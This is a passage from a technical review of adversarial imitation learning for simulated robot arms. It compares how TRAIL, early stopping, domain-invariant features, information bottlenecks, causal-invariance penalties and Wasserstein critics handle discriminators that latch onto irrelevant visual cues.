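Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well in tests on putting a block in a box and stacking a banana. Performance gradually declined beyond 20, presumably because the expert has begun the task by then and the frames also differ in ways relevant to the task.

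### Actor early stopping

The constraint does not solve a problem that arises when the agent succeeds. Once the arm can lift the block, its recordings contain many frames of the block in the air, and the discriminator is trained to classify all of them as the agent's. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) calls such successes false negatives and finds that they can significantly hinder learning.

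For example, suppose the block is in the air in half of the expert's frames. The trained arm takes 50 steps to lift it and holds it for the other 150 steps of an attempt, so the block is up in 75% of the arm's frames. The ideal score is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.40 for a frame with the block up and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 for a frame with the block on the table, so holding the block now earns less than leaving it on the table.

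Żołna and colleagues prevent this with *actor early stopping*, which ends an attempt soon after it begins to succeed and starts a new one. The attempt ends when the discriminator's score has been above the median score of the attempt so far for 10 steps in a row (the *patience*). In the example, the arm's attempts would last about 60 steps, with the block up for the last 10. The ideal score rises to 0.75 for a frame with the block up and falls to 0.38 for one with the block on the table, so the arm is again rewarded for lifting the block.

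Because the program cuts most of the arm's success out of the agent's recordings, they can no longer match the expert's, even if the arm performs perfectly. GAIL's guarantee that the game ends with equal distributions therefore no longer applies, but the arm also isn't limited to the expert's level. On lifting with two extra blocks, TRAIL's agent outperformed the human demonstrators.

The researchers tested early stopping without the constraint on three tasks with the Jaco arm: lifting a red block, putting it in a box, and stacking it on a blue block. It reached human performance on all three. Stopping based on the true task reward worked even better, but a robot that learns from recordings doesn't have that reward. Stopping every attempt after a fixed number of steps could also work very well, but the best number differed between tasks, and the stacking results were very sensitive to that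 number.

But early stopping depends on the discriminator's score. If the score reflects only the colour of the gripper, it hardly changes when the gripper lifts the block, and comparing it with the median is of little use. Early stopping can therefore keep a working discriminator from going wrong later, but it can't be expected to repair one that has relied on such a cue from the start.

### Lifting among extra blocks

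For each task, a person steered the simulated arm with a hand-held controller to record 100 demonstrations. The agent received 64-by-64-pixel camera images and measurements from the arm's joints and sensors, while the discriminator used 48-by-48-pixel images. Each test attempt lasted 200 steps and scored 1 for each step at which the task was solved. The agents trained with TRAIL or GAIL never received this score.

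When the red block was the only one in the Sawyer arm's workspace, every method learned to lift it satisfactorily. The researchers then added a green and a blue block, both irrelevant to the task. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before, so the extra blocks had not made the images much harder for a policy to learn from. The GAIL agents got worse. GAIL with early stopping scored about 30 points, while TRAIL scored about 180, which means it kept the red block in the air for 90% of the steps on average.

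To find out why GAIL failed, the researchers started every training attempt with the blocks placed as in one of the demonstrations, so that the first frames could not be used to tell the agent's attempts from the demonstrations. Test attempts still began with random arrangements. The researchers concluded that memorisation of the 100 starting arrangements was a major cause of the failure. But training on only 100 arrangements also gives the agent less practice with new ones. A GAIL agent trained this way could therefore have a good reward and still do worse in the test than TRAIL, which can train on all arrangements.

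The researchers also looked for memorisation in the discriminator. They attached two small extra classifiers to its image network, without letting them influence the network's own training. The first was trained to distinguish expert from agent using only the first frame. The second was trained to identify which of two random halves of the demonstrations a frame came from. Because the split was random, only features that identify individual demonstrations could help. Both classifiers did better on the features of GAIL with early stopping than on TRAIL's. Neither fell to 50% accuracy with TRAIL, and the researchers did not expect it to, because the task requires some features that distinguish one demonstration from another, such as the position of the red block.

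The clearest evidence came from 25 demonstrations held out of training. GAIL with early stopping gave the training demonstrations scores close to 1 and the held-out ones about 0.25, although a person had performed both sets in the same way. TRAIL's average scores for the two sets were almost identical.

### When the expert's arm has a different appearance

More demonstrations remove differences in starting arrangements, but not a difference in appearance. In a harder version of the task with extra blocks, the expert's arm looked different from the agent's, so GAIL's discriminator could trivially tell their recordings apart, and GAIL made no progress. TRAIL took longer than before but eventually beat behavioural cloning, which the changed appearance did not affect. Early frames, random-policy frames and a mixture of the two worked equally well as constraining sets, so the researchers used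 early frames everywhere else.

Two further tests supported this view. When the demonstrations came from a different body, GAIL failed to learn lifting even with augmented images. When the demonstrations showed an object of a different colour, GAIL still learned something but did worse. TRAIL did better than GAIL in both cases.

These tests are more relevant to the gripper problem than the extra blocks are, because the cue was in every frame and no policy could remove it. They also address, at least for these tasks, the worry that a network might ignore appearance in the early frames and use it later. If TRAIL's discriminator had done this much, its agent should have failed as GAIL's did.

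TRAIL also did better on three harder tasks with no deliberately added cue: stacking blocks with the Sawyer arm, and inserting a block and stacking a banana with the Jaco arm. An accidental cue, such as the starting arrangement, could explain this.

### Whether generic regularisation is enough

Regularisation is the usual remedy for a classifier that memorises its training data. It limits the network or varies its inputs so that the classifier performs as well on new data as on old. Żołna and colleagues argue that no such technique can be enough when the expert's recordings differ systematically from the agent's. A discriminator that uses the background can generalise perfectly to new recordings and give zero reward to every agent frame it has never encountered, which leaves no drop in performance for regularisation to correct.

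The argument is sound for a cue such as the gripper's colour. It doesn't apply to the 100 memorised arrangements, where the gap between training data and new data is large and the paper's experiments support it less.

The researchers first tried data augmentation, which randomly distorts the discriminator's images during training. They varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, added noise, and sometimes left out one camera. The scores below are each method's best in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs.

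| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block alone | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Red block alone | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Two extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation without the constraint reached only 30, as the argument would predict, but the constraint without augmentation reached only 10, so neither helped much without the other. This is probably because a network that can memorise undistorted images can also memorise the early frames as exceptions. It can then satisfy the constraint on those frames and still recognise the demonstrations by their block arrangements in all later frames. Augmentation's random distortions make such memorising harder. If so, generic regularisation allows TRAIL's constraint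 to carry over from the early frames to the rest of the attempt.

TRAIL with augmentation scored higher with the extra blocks than without them. Extra blocks are very unlikely to make lifting easier, so a difference of 10 or 20 points in the table is probably noise or an effect of the 12-hour limit.

Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks.

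A method that Reed and colleagues proposed in 2018 produced the result that fits the argument least well. It passes the images through a convolutional network with fixed random weights and trains only a tiny discriminator on the output. It requires no knowledge of which features matter, so it is as generic as augmentation. Yet it performed reasonably with the extra blocks, and with early stopping it was the only method apart from TRAIL to beat behavioural cloning on that task. It still eventually overfitted and performed clearly worse than TRAIL. It probably did as well as it did because a random network can't adapt its features to pick out 100 particular arrangements. But the network would still pass on a large difference in colour, so there is little reason to expect it to help with the gripper. When discussing the tests with a changed appearance, the researchers compare TRAIL only with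 GAIL and behavioural cloning, so that expectation is untested.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020), a second study with the same first author, tested the constraint against generic regularisation. It trained agents from an archive of 8,000 simulated attempts per task, without any new practice. A few hundred of the successful attempts served as demonstrations. The generic regularisation combined augmentation with training the reward model on only half of the remaining attempts. Adding TRAIL's constraint raised the score on a sliding task from 173 to 224, compared with 312 for an agent with the true reward. On a banana-stacking task, it lowered the score from 232 to 178.

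An early version of the TRAIL paper claimed that constraining sets that capture only some irrelevant differences would "always help". The banana result is evidence against that, though the method was slightly different. In the offline study, the agent could not collect new attempts in response to its reward, and the reversed loss switched on when the expert's early frames had the higher average score, rather than when accuracy reached one half. The demonstrations also came from the same archive as the other attempts, so the constraint had no difference in appearance to remove.

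### A discriminator that is always right

If the diagnosis is correct, even a discriminator that classifies every frame correctly should provide a poor reward for training. The researchers tested this with an oracle that gives a fixed reward of 1 for expert frames and 0 for agent frames. Agents trained on this reward still reached about half of TRAIL's score when only the red block was present, but they scored below 5 when the two extra blocks were added.

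The partial success with one block came from the expert's actions in the replay memory. TRAIL's discriminator uses only images, which the researchers present as an advantage because it doesn't require observing the expert's actions and allows the expert to have different actions from the agent. But in each update, their learning algorithm draws transitions from both the agent's attempts and the demonstrations, with the actions included. A second network, which estimates the future reward from each action, therefore learns that the expert's actions in the expert's states lead to a long run of rewards of one. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates.

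*SQIL* (2019) turned this effect into a method. It gives a constant reward of 1 for demonstrated actions in demonstrated states and 0 for everything else. It can be as effective as more complex methods that learn a reward.

TRAIL as tested is not strictly imitation from observation, because its agent learns from the expert's actions, although its reward uses only images. The value network could not take as input the actions of an expert arm with different joints, so gaining the advantage that the researchers claim for an image-only reward would require leaving the demonstrations out of the replay memory. The comparison between TRAIL and GAIL still holds, because both used the same memory, and the gain from 30 to 180 with the extra blocks came from the constraint. The expert's actions were also not enough for success. On stacking with the Jaco arm, an agent that had the demonstrations in its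 memory and the true task reward failed, while GAIL with early stopping succeeded. But the expert's actions probably raised every method's absolute scores, and TRAIL's agent might learn more slowly without them.

The oracle's failure with the extra blocks complicates the view that the discriminator is at fault. These agents had no learned discriminator for the blocks to mislead, yet their score fell from half of TRAIL's to almost nothing. The value network may have relied on the same cue. It could recognise the demonstrations by the arrangement of the three blocks and assign those states a high value whatever the action, so it learned little about which actions were good. An agent with the same kind of value network did well with TRAIL's reward. An informative reward apparently protects the value network too, but the cue can harm both the discriminator and the value network.

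The offline study repeated the test with fixed rewards, which it describes as imitating a completely overfitted reward model. The agents scored 58 on sliding and 208 on stacking the banana. The version with TRAIL's constraint scored only 178 on stacking, so even a completely uninformative reward can do relatively well when the algorithm learns from recorded actions.

### Choosing the frames

TRAIL works only if someone can identify frames that carry no information about the task. For a robot arm that starts at rest above a table, the first second is a good choice, but it is a worse one if the expert starts moving at once or if the starting position is part of what the agent should learn. Other researchers avoid having to choose frames by removing domain information from the discriminator's features or by limiting how much information the discriminator receives.

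Żołna and colleagues concede that one could always contrive differences that change over time, which would make the choice of frames hard. If a lamp beside the expert's table brightens halfway through each attempt, the first ten frames will look the same in both sets of recordings, so constraining the discriminator on those frames won't stop it from using the lamp. Random-policy frames would include the change only if the random attempts lasted long enough. Neither choice covers cues in the expert's movement, such as a tremor in the hand, because the early frames contain almost no movement and the random frames contain none of the expert's. The risk was smaller in these experiments because the discriminator normally received single frames, in which speed is hard to detect.

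A later paper, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), tries to do without chosen frames. It divides the discriminator's inputs into causal and spurious features and adds a penalty that favours features whose relation to the expert label stays the same across settings. The data must therefore come from varied settings, such as demonstrations from several experts or a replay memory with attempts from many earlier policies. On a simulated four-legged walker, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also report a consistent benefit on a simple navigation task, but their figures are mixed. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL came closer to the target without the penalty than with it at any strength.

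These tests used positions and joint measurements, not images. The gripper would be a hard case for the method. If every demonstration shows a light gripper and every attempt by the agent shows a dark one, the relation between colour and label is the same in all settings. Colour would then count as a reliable feature under the penalty, unless someone recorded demonstrations with grippers of several colours.

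## Removing the cue from what the discriminator sees

TRAIL gives the discriminator ordinary images and changes its loss. Other researchers agree on the cause of the problem but first convert the images into a list of numbers (*features*) that should leave out the gripper's colour, and give the discriminator only those features. The knowledge that colour doesn't matter still has to come from somewhere, and the methods differ mainly in its source.

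### Features that do not reveal the setting

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) wanted an agent to learn from videos shot from a different angle than its own. They split the discriminator into an image feature extractor and a classifier that labels the behaviour as expert or non-expert. They added a second classifier that uses the same features to predict the recording's *domain*, meaning the robot's appearance, the lighting and the camera.

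The domain classifier learns normally, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the extractor. The extractor therefore learns to suppress features that help identify the domain. In the block task, the domain classifier would soon use the gripper's shade, and the reversed gradient would then weaken the features that encode it. A weight λ scales the reversed gradient relative to the ordinary gradient from the behaviour classifier.

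Removing the cue requires more than expert videos and the agent's own attempts. With only these, a light gripper would always indicate both the expert's domain and expert behaviour, so the two classifiers would have identical labels, and any feature useful to one would be useful to the other. Stadie and colleagues therefore also recorded a non-expert policy in the expert's domain. In the block task, these videos would show a light gripper that leaves the block on the table. The block's height would then still identify expert behaviour, but colour alone would not. However, recording such failures requires access to the expert's robot, and demonstrations found online don't include them.

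They tested the method on three simple simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the domains differed in camera angle, by about 40 degrees, and in the colour of the target. In the pendulum task only the colour of the pole differed, which makes it a small version of the gripper problem. The agent learned reasonable policies in all three tasks, and it needed the domain classifier to perform well in each.

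However, the results depended on the weight λ. When it was too low, the agent learned slowly and the features still revealed the domain, and when it was too high, the extractor destroyed information too quickly for the reward to be accurate. Changing the camera angle in the pendulum task also left too little information in the features, and learning failed.

### How much information the features may keep

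It is hard to remove information about the domain without also removing signs of expertise, because those signs help identify the domain. The expert holds the block in the air more often than the agent does, so a frame with a raised block probably comes from the expert's domain. A method that removed all information about the domain would also have to remove the height of the block.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, use a small example to prove that making features independent of the domain can leave the discriminator with nothing to learn from. Each observation in the example consists of two binary digits. The first is 1 in the expert's domain and 0 in the agent's, like the colour of the gripper. The second is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. The expert is at the target in 8 of its 12 observations and the agent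 in 2 of its 12, so the second digit also carries information about the domain. An observation at the target comes from the expert's domain with probability 4/5, and any other observation with probability 2/7. Features that are independent of the domain therefore cannot contain either digit.

The amount of information that the features z contain about the domain d is their *mutual information*,

I(z; d) = H(d) − H(d | z)

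where H(d) is the uncertainty about the domain, in bits, and H(d | z) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. With equal numbers of observations from the two domains, H(d) is 1 bit. The first digit in the example removes all of this uncertainty, so it contains 1 bit about the domain. The second contains only about 0.2 bits. A limit of 0 excludes both digits, while a limit between 0.2 and 1 admits the useful one and excludes an exact copy of the other.

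Cetin and Celiktutan's method, DisentanGAIL, sets the limit for the expert's and the agent's frames at 0.99 bits. In theory this is a weak restriction, because a feature that gets the gripper's colour wrong in only about one frame in 1,200 satisfies it.

A second, much stricter limit holds the mutual information to 0.001 bits on recordings of random behaviour from both domains. Since nobody is attempting the task in these recordings, the researchers assume that progress is about equal in the two sets, so any remaining difference must be irrelevant. TRAIL relies on the same assumption when it uses random-policy frames, but it limits the discriminator's accuracy instead of the features.

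Enforcing either limit requires estimating the mutual information with another neural network. If that network has temporarily stopped improving, the extractor can encode the domain in a form the network doesn't detect. To make this harder, Cetin and Celiktutan train two such networks and use the higher estimate. They also limit how sharply the discriminator's output can change as its input features change.

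Tests of the method used simulated tasks with colour images, scored on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The scores below are the best each method reached during training, averaged over repeated runs. In the pendulum test only the colour changed, and in the reaching test the camera tilted by 14 degrees. In the pushing and striking tests, the expert's arm differed from the agent's in both colour and build.

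| Method | Pendulum, other colour | Reaching, tilted camera | Pushing, other arm | Striking, other arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL, both limits | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DisentanGAIL without the random recordings | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Same system with Stadie's domain classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Same system with no protection | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Stadie's original program | 0.31 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

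Stadie's original program did badly even on the pendulum with a different colour, the kind of test on which it had succeeded in 2017. With five times as much practice, it still reached only 0.52. Part of the gap comes from the learning algorithm, since Stadie's program discards old attempts and DisentanGAIL reuses them. The third row gives a fairer comparison because its domain classifier runs inside the newer system. On the colour change, the domain classifier scored 0.83 and the mutual-information limits 0.89, a difference too small to separate the two methods given how much the runs varied. The mutual-information limits were clearly better for the tilted camera and the other arms.

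The results without protection are hard to explain with any simple account of the stall. When expert and agent looked the same, the unprotected discriminator led to scores of 1.02 on the pendulum and 0.99 on reaching. The new colour reduced the pendulum score to 0.68, a real loss but far from a standstill. The reward formula may explain this. Cetin and Celiktutan used the logit, which keeps the difference between good and bad states when a cue lowers every score equally, and they made all attempts equally long. The scores also record each run's best moment, so a later decline would not show.

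The effect of the random recordings is harder to pin down, because the researchers used them both for the second limit and as examples of non-expert behaviour. Some of these examples came from the expert's domain, so, like Stadie's recorded failures, they made appearance less useful to the discriminator. Leaving the recordings out removed this effect and that of the second limit together. The first limit had a larger effect than one would expect from its loose value. It accounts for the rise from 0.20 to 0.59 in the reaching test, perhaps because the program relaxes its penalty only when the estimate falls below half the limit.

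The researchers also tried tighter values of the first limit. Between 0.25 and 0.99 bits, the scores for changed colour and tilted camera stayed between 0.86 and 0.94, but at 0.01 bits they fell to 0.59 and 0.65. The exact limit therefore hardly matters over a wide range, but removing nearly all information about the domain is harmful, as expected from the two-digit example.

### Limiting the total amount of information

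*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) proposes limiting how much information the discriminator's features contain about the image as a whole. This requires no extra recordings and no judgement about what is irrelevant, so an engineer can use it even when there is no way to record random behaviour on the expert's robot.

An encoder computes a mean and a variance for every feature and then draws the features at random from the resulting normal distribution. The larger the variance, the less the features reveal about the image. The discriminator receives only the random draw. Training keeps the average of KL(E(z | s) ‖ r(z)) below a limit I_c, where E(z | s) is the encoder's distribution for image s and r(z) is a standard normal distribution. This average is never smaller than the mutual information between image and features, so limiting it limits the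 mutual information too. The weight β of the penalty adjusts itself after each step:

β ← max(0, β + α(average KL − I_c))

Here α is a step size. The penalty grows while the features contain too much information and shrinks once they are within the limit.

Separating two equally common classes without error takes 1 bit, so a bottleneck with a limit below that forces the discriminator to make mistakes. At 0.5 bits, for example, it must misclassify at least 11% of the frames. Adding noise directly to the images has a similar purpose, but the right amount depends on how far apart the two sets of images are. The bottleneck instead adds noise to compressed features and adjusts that noise during training.

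Peng and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated humanoid acrobatic skills from motion-capture data. They also trained other simulated characters directly from video to perform movements such as running, with substantially better results than earlier adversarial methods. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a tight enough limit prevents the generator's gradient from vanishing. The proof is less relevant to a robot's policy, which learns from scores rather than from that gradient.

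The method's weakness for the gripper is that it limits how much information gets through but not which information. The encoder learns to reduce the discriminator's loss, so it keeps whatever best separates expert from agent, which in the block task is the colour. With a limit of 0.5 bits, the discriminator might give every agent frame a score of about 0.11 instead of 0.001, but a frame with the block in the air could still receive no more reward than one with the block on the table. Peng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that bottlenecks encourage networks to ignore irrelevant cues, but in that work a cue is irrelevant if it doesn't help to predict the label, and here the colour predicts the label perfectly.

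Reed and colleagues instead limit the discriminator's flexibility by using fixed random features. These did reasonably well with the extra blocks in tests by Żołna and colleagues, but they too would pass a large difference in colour on to the discriminator.

### Features learned for controlling the robot

Controlling a robot arm doesn't require knowing the colour of its gripper, so features that contain only what is useful for control might omit the colour without anyone having to identify it as irrelevant.

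In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023) train their features together with a network that predicts the agent's future reward. The features come from a stack of recent frames, which the researchers randomly distort during training. The discriminator compares pairs of successive features. The discriminator's gradient does not reach the feature extractor, so it cannot reshape the features to make expert and agent easier to tell apart. The method, LAIfO, uses neither the expert's actions nor extra recordings.

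They justify it with a bound on the difference between the total discounted rewards J that expert and agent earn under the true reward:

|J(π_E) − J(π)| ≤ (2 R_max / (1 − γ)) · TV

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and TV is the total variation distance between the expert's and the agent's distributions of feature transitions. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound assumes that the expert and agent act in the same environment, that the reward depends on the states before and after a step, and that the features contain everything the frames reveal about the robot's true state. If the features encoded a difference in colour between the expert's and the agent's frames, TV would be 1 for every policy. The bound would then be 2 R_max / (1 − γ), which the difference in return between any two policies can't exceed anyway.

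Giammarino and colleagues compared LAIfO with PatchAIL, a method that scores patches of the image separately, on 13 simulated control tasks. LAIfO had the higher average final score on nine of them. It matched the expert's score of 960 on a walking task and scored 618 against the expert's 640 on a running task. On a four-legged walker, it scored only 594 against the expert's 970, but PatchAIL scored 263. On the 11 tasks where the comparison was possible, LAIfO reached three-quarters of the expert's score in 15% to 90% of PatchAIL's computing time. With one running demonstration instead of 100, LAIfO still scored 612.

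None of these tests included a visual mismatch, because the experiments, like the theory, assume that the expert and the agent share the same environment. The researchers leave differences in appearance to future work. The features may also fail to handle the gripper. The reward-predicting network trains only on the agent's frames, all of which show a dark gripper, so representing the colour doesn't help it predict reward. But nothing in that training makes it give a light gripper the same features as a dark one. The expert's frames would be unlike any the extractor was trained on, and their features could easily differ enough from the agent's for the discriminator to separate them.

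*Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses visual mismatch directly. It shows the same simulated robot standing against a plain background and then against a different one. Standing should earn a high reward in both pictures, but an ordinary imitation reward may be low in the second because the background doesn't match the expert's.

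Their method, RILIR, trains the features with an *inverse dynamics* network, which predicts the action taken between two successive frames from their features. The robot's limb movements help with this prediction, while a background normally doesn't. The network trains on both the agent's and the expert's recordings, so the method needs the expert's actions and is not imitation from observation. It also assumes that an action has the same effect in both settings.

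Li and colleagues recorded demonstrations in clean simulated environments and trained the agents in visually altered ones. On two tasks, swinging up a pole and keeping a walker upright, they tried changed backgrounds, white noise and random masking of parts of the image. All the methods performed almost equally well in clean environments, so differences in the altered ones can be attributed to the visual changes. With noise or masking, RILIR approached the expert's performance in far fewer attempts than the other methods. In a further test with masking on two manipulation and two locomotion tasks, its final performance was within 5% of the expert's. PatchAIL, which had done well in clean environments, did much worse under these changes.

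Changed backgrounds were considerably harder. RILIR still learned something and beat the other methods, but its near-expert results came from the noise and masking tests. The reward also combines a discriminator with a comparison of whole attempts, so the features don't account for all of RILIR's performance. However, on two masked tasks, removing the action prediction lowered final performance, whereas removing the discriminator mainly slowed learning.

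Training an inverse dynamics network is less likely to remove the colour of a gripper than that of a background, because the network must track the gripper to predict the arm's actions. It could track a light gripper with one set of features and a dark gripper with another, and still predict every action correctly. The network may also fail to represent the block's height, since two frames of the arm are usually enough to infer the arm's command. Li and colleagues reduce this second risk by training the same features to predict future reward. They acknowledge that the method may fail if the two settings look very different or if actions have different effects in them.

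### Comparing demonstrations from several settings

Recordings from more than one setting can provide evidence about which cues are irrelevant. Ovinnikov and Buhmann's causal-invariance penalty uses this evidence, but it changes the discriminator's loss rather than its input.

Suppose two people demonstrate the block task, one with a trembling hand and the other with a steady one. A discriminator that treats tremor as a sign of expertise gives the first person high scores and the second low scores. If its logit is multiplied by a number w, starting at 1, increasing w would lower the loss on the first person's recordings but raise it on the second's. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss with respect to w, computed separately for each person's recordings, so it is large for this discriminator. It is small for a discriminator that relies on the height of the block, because height has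 the same relation to expertise in both sets of recordings and one value of w suits both.

The four-legged walker improved the most in the experiments. On a simulated running robot, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019. These results came from an algorithm that reuses attempts by earlier policies, which provides the variety that the penalty needs. When the researchers used an algorithm that discards old attempts, the four-legged walker failed with or without the penalty, scoring 26 and 18 points. The running robot scored 2,788 with this penalty and 4,118 with an ordinary penalty on the discriminator's slope. Variety may explain the difference between the algorithms, but the researchers did not test its effect separately.

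*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) extends the idea and tests whether the learned rewards still work in a changed setting. Policies trained in the new setting did better with the invariance penalty than without it. But the right penalty strength depended heavily on the data and the task, and the paper offers no automatic way to choose it. The paper also describes causally invariant features as overly conservative. This resembles the problem with Stadie's features, where a strict enough requirement can exclude useful information.

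*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) shows when the principle works well, although it applies it to a policy that copies the expert's actions, with no discriminator. The researchers added between 3 and 12 irrelevant variables to a pole-balancing task. Each was a multiple of a genuine measurement, and the multiplier changed from one training environment to the next, which made it possible to identify the unreliable variables. As the researchers added more of them, the policy kept performing well while behavioural cloning got worse.

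### Why the recordings alone are not enough

Suppose the expert's videos show a raised block and a lit lamp, while the agent's show a block on the table and an unlit lamp. The lamp is a superficial cue if the task is to lift the block, but the block is the cue if the task is to switch on the lamp. The videos could be identical in both cases, so any procedure that identifies the cue from the videos alone must give the same answer for both tasks and will be wrong for at least one. A larger network or a better measure of information can't fix this, because neither adds information about what the task is.

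Random behaviour recorded on both robots would help here. If the lamp is lit even when the expert's arm moves at random, lighting it took no skill. Such recordings are still standard in the field. A 2025 survey by Burnwal and colleagues describes extra recordings from both expert and imitator as the way to align the two when their viewpoints differ. Methods without such recordings rely on something else that the two sets of videos don't contain, such as the expert's actions or the assumption that both robots share one environment.

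The agent can get information that the videos lack by acting and observing the results. It might learn to disregard anything that its own commands never change, such as the colour of its gripper. But an untrained arm seldom touches the block, so in early attempts the block's height would seem as fixed as the gripper's colour, and this rule would discard both.

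## The view that the measure of difference is at fault

The remedies so far keep the classifier and change what it can learn from. Another view is that the classifier measures the wrong thing. It is trained only to label each frame as coming from the expert or not. Once it can separate the agent's recordings from the expert's, it can give the same score to an arm that misses the block by a centimetre and one that misses it by half a metre. If this is the main problem, the agent's reward should depend on how far its observations are from the expert's.

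### Two definitions of the same distance

The usual choice is the *Wasserstein distance*. It requires a *ground distance* d(x, y) between two single observations, such as the difference in the height of the block or the Euclidean distance between two lists of joint angles. The Wasserstein distance extends this to whole sets of recordings by finding the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

W(p_agent, p_E) = min over Γ: Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

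Γ is a *transport plan*, and Γ(x, y) is how much probability it moves from the agent's observation x to the expert's observation y. Γ(x, y) must sum to p_agent(x) over all y and to p_E(y) over all x. The standard analogy is a person shovelling piles of earth into holes, where the effort for each shovelful is the distance it travels.

Suppose the block is at heights of 0, 0 and 10 cm in the three frames of the agent's recording, and at 0, 10 and 20 cm in the expert's. The plan with the least total movement leaves one frame at 0, moves the second from 0 to 10, and moves the third from 10 to 20. That is 20 cm of movement over three frames, so the distance is the average, about 6.7 cm.

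The second definition involves no plan. It looks for a function f that scores the expert's observations as far above the agent's as possible:

W(p_agent, p_E) = max over f: E_expert[f] − E_agent[f], where |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

The condition limits the slope of f to 1 (such a function is called 1-Lipschitz). Without it, multiplying f's scores by a large enough number could make the gap arbitrarily large. In the example, f can be the height of the block. The average height is 10 cm for the expert and 3.3 cm for the agent, so the gap is again 6.7 cm.

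For any plan, the gap equals the sum of Γ(x, y) · (f(y) − f(x)). The slope limit keeps each difference f(y) − f(x) at or below d(x, y), so no permitted function can produce a gap larger than the cost of any plan. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest gap equals the smallest cost, so the two definitions give the same result. Methods based on the first definition compute a plan, while those based on the second train a network to serve as f.

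### An agent that approaches along a line

The simplest example has no visual cue. The expert's only observation lies at position 0 on a line, and the agent's lies at position d. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if d is 0 and log 2 for every other d. The Wasserstein distance is d, since the only possible transport plan moves everything from d to 0. If the agent moves from 5 to 4, the Wasserstein distance falls by 1, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2.

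The function f also provides a reward between the two points. For f(0) to exceed f(d) by d, f has to fall at the full permitted slope all the way from 0 to d, so f(x) = −x plus a constant at every position in between, including those the agent has never visited. If the agent at 5 happens to reach 4.9, its reward rises by 0.1. An ideal discriminator, by contrast, gives 0 wherever the agent has been, and its loss does not determine its scores at unvisited positions between the points, so a real network's scores there may or may not slope the right way.

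Training also differs, because a discriminator learns less from each agent frame as it grows confident. The gap E_expert[f] − E_agent[f] is linear in f, so training pushes each agent frame's score down with the same force however low it already is, and only the slope limit stops it. An engineer can therefore train f as thoroughly as possible, whereas a discriminator trained that way is likely to saturate.

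A small Wasserstein distance, W, can also limit the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove that if a function has a slope of at most L, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L · W. If the true reward is such a function, the agent's average reward per step is within L · W of the expert's. This bound tightens as the agent's distribution moves closer to the expert's, whereas the bound that Giammarino and colleagues use for LAIfO stays at its largest value as long as the two distributions don't overlap.

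### A critic in place of the discriminator

A network trained to serve as f is called a *critic*. It replaces the discriminator, and its output f(s) is usually the reward. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The difficult part is the slope limit, because an ordinary network can have any slope. The earliest critics for image generators clipped every network weight to a small range. The usual method now is a *gradient penalty*, which makes the critic's loss

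E_agent[f(x)] − E_expert[f(y)] + λ · E[(‖∇f(z)‖ − 1)²]

Here z is a random point on the line between an agent observation and an expert observation, ∇f(z) is the slope of the critic there, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 on these lines, where the example suggests it should be 1. A weaker version penalises only slopes above 1. Both versions enforce the limit only approximately, and Zhu and colleagues write that critic-based methods "live or die by Lipschitz control". They add that penalising the Euclidean slope ties the critic to Euclidean distance between its inputs, whether or not that is a sensible way to compare observations.

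*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, or WAIL, applies this idea to GAIL's setting. Xiao and colleagues enforce the limit on pairs of observations instead of on slopes. For an agent observation x and an expert observation y, the critic pays a penalty of

[f(y) − f(x) − d(x, y)]₊² / 4ε

where the subscript + replaces negative values by 0. The penalty applies only when the difference in score exceeds the distance, and a smaller ε makes it stricter. Their analysis also connects the critic to the discriminator. In the general transport problem, two separate functions replace f and −f, and their sum may not exceed the ground distance. If these functions are log D and log(1 − D), their sum is never positive, so any constant ground distance satisfies the limit, and the objective becomes GAIL's. Seen this way, GAIL works with a ground distance that is the same for every pair of observations,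 which is why moving closer doesn't help.

Xiao and colleagues compared WAIL with GAIL and behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. The inputs were vectors of states and actions, not images, and the ground distance was Euclidean. WAIL did better than both on almost every task and amount of data. With a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs, it approached the expert's performance on all nine tasks. On a reaching task, GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations to match the expert.

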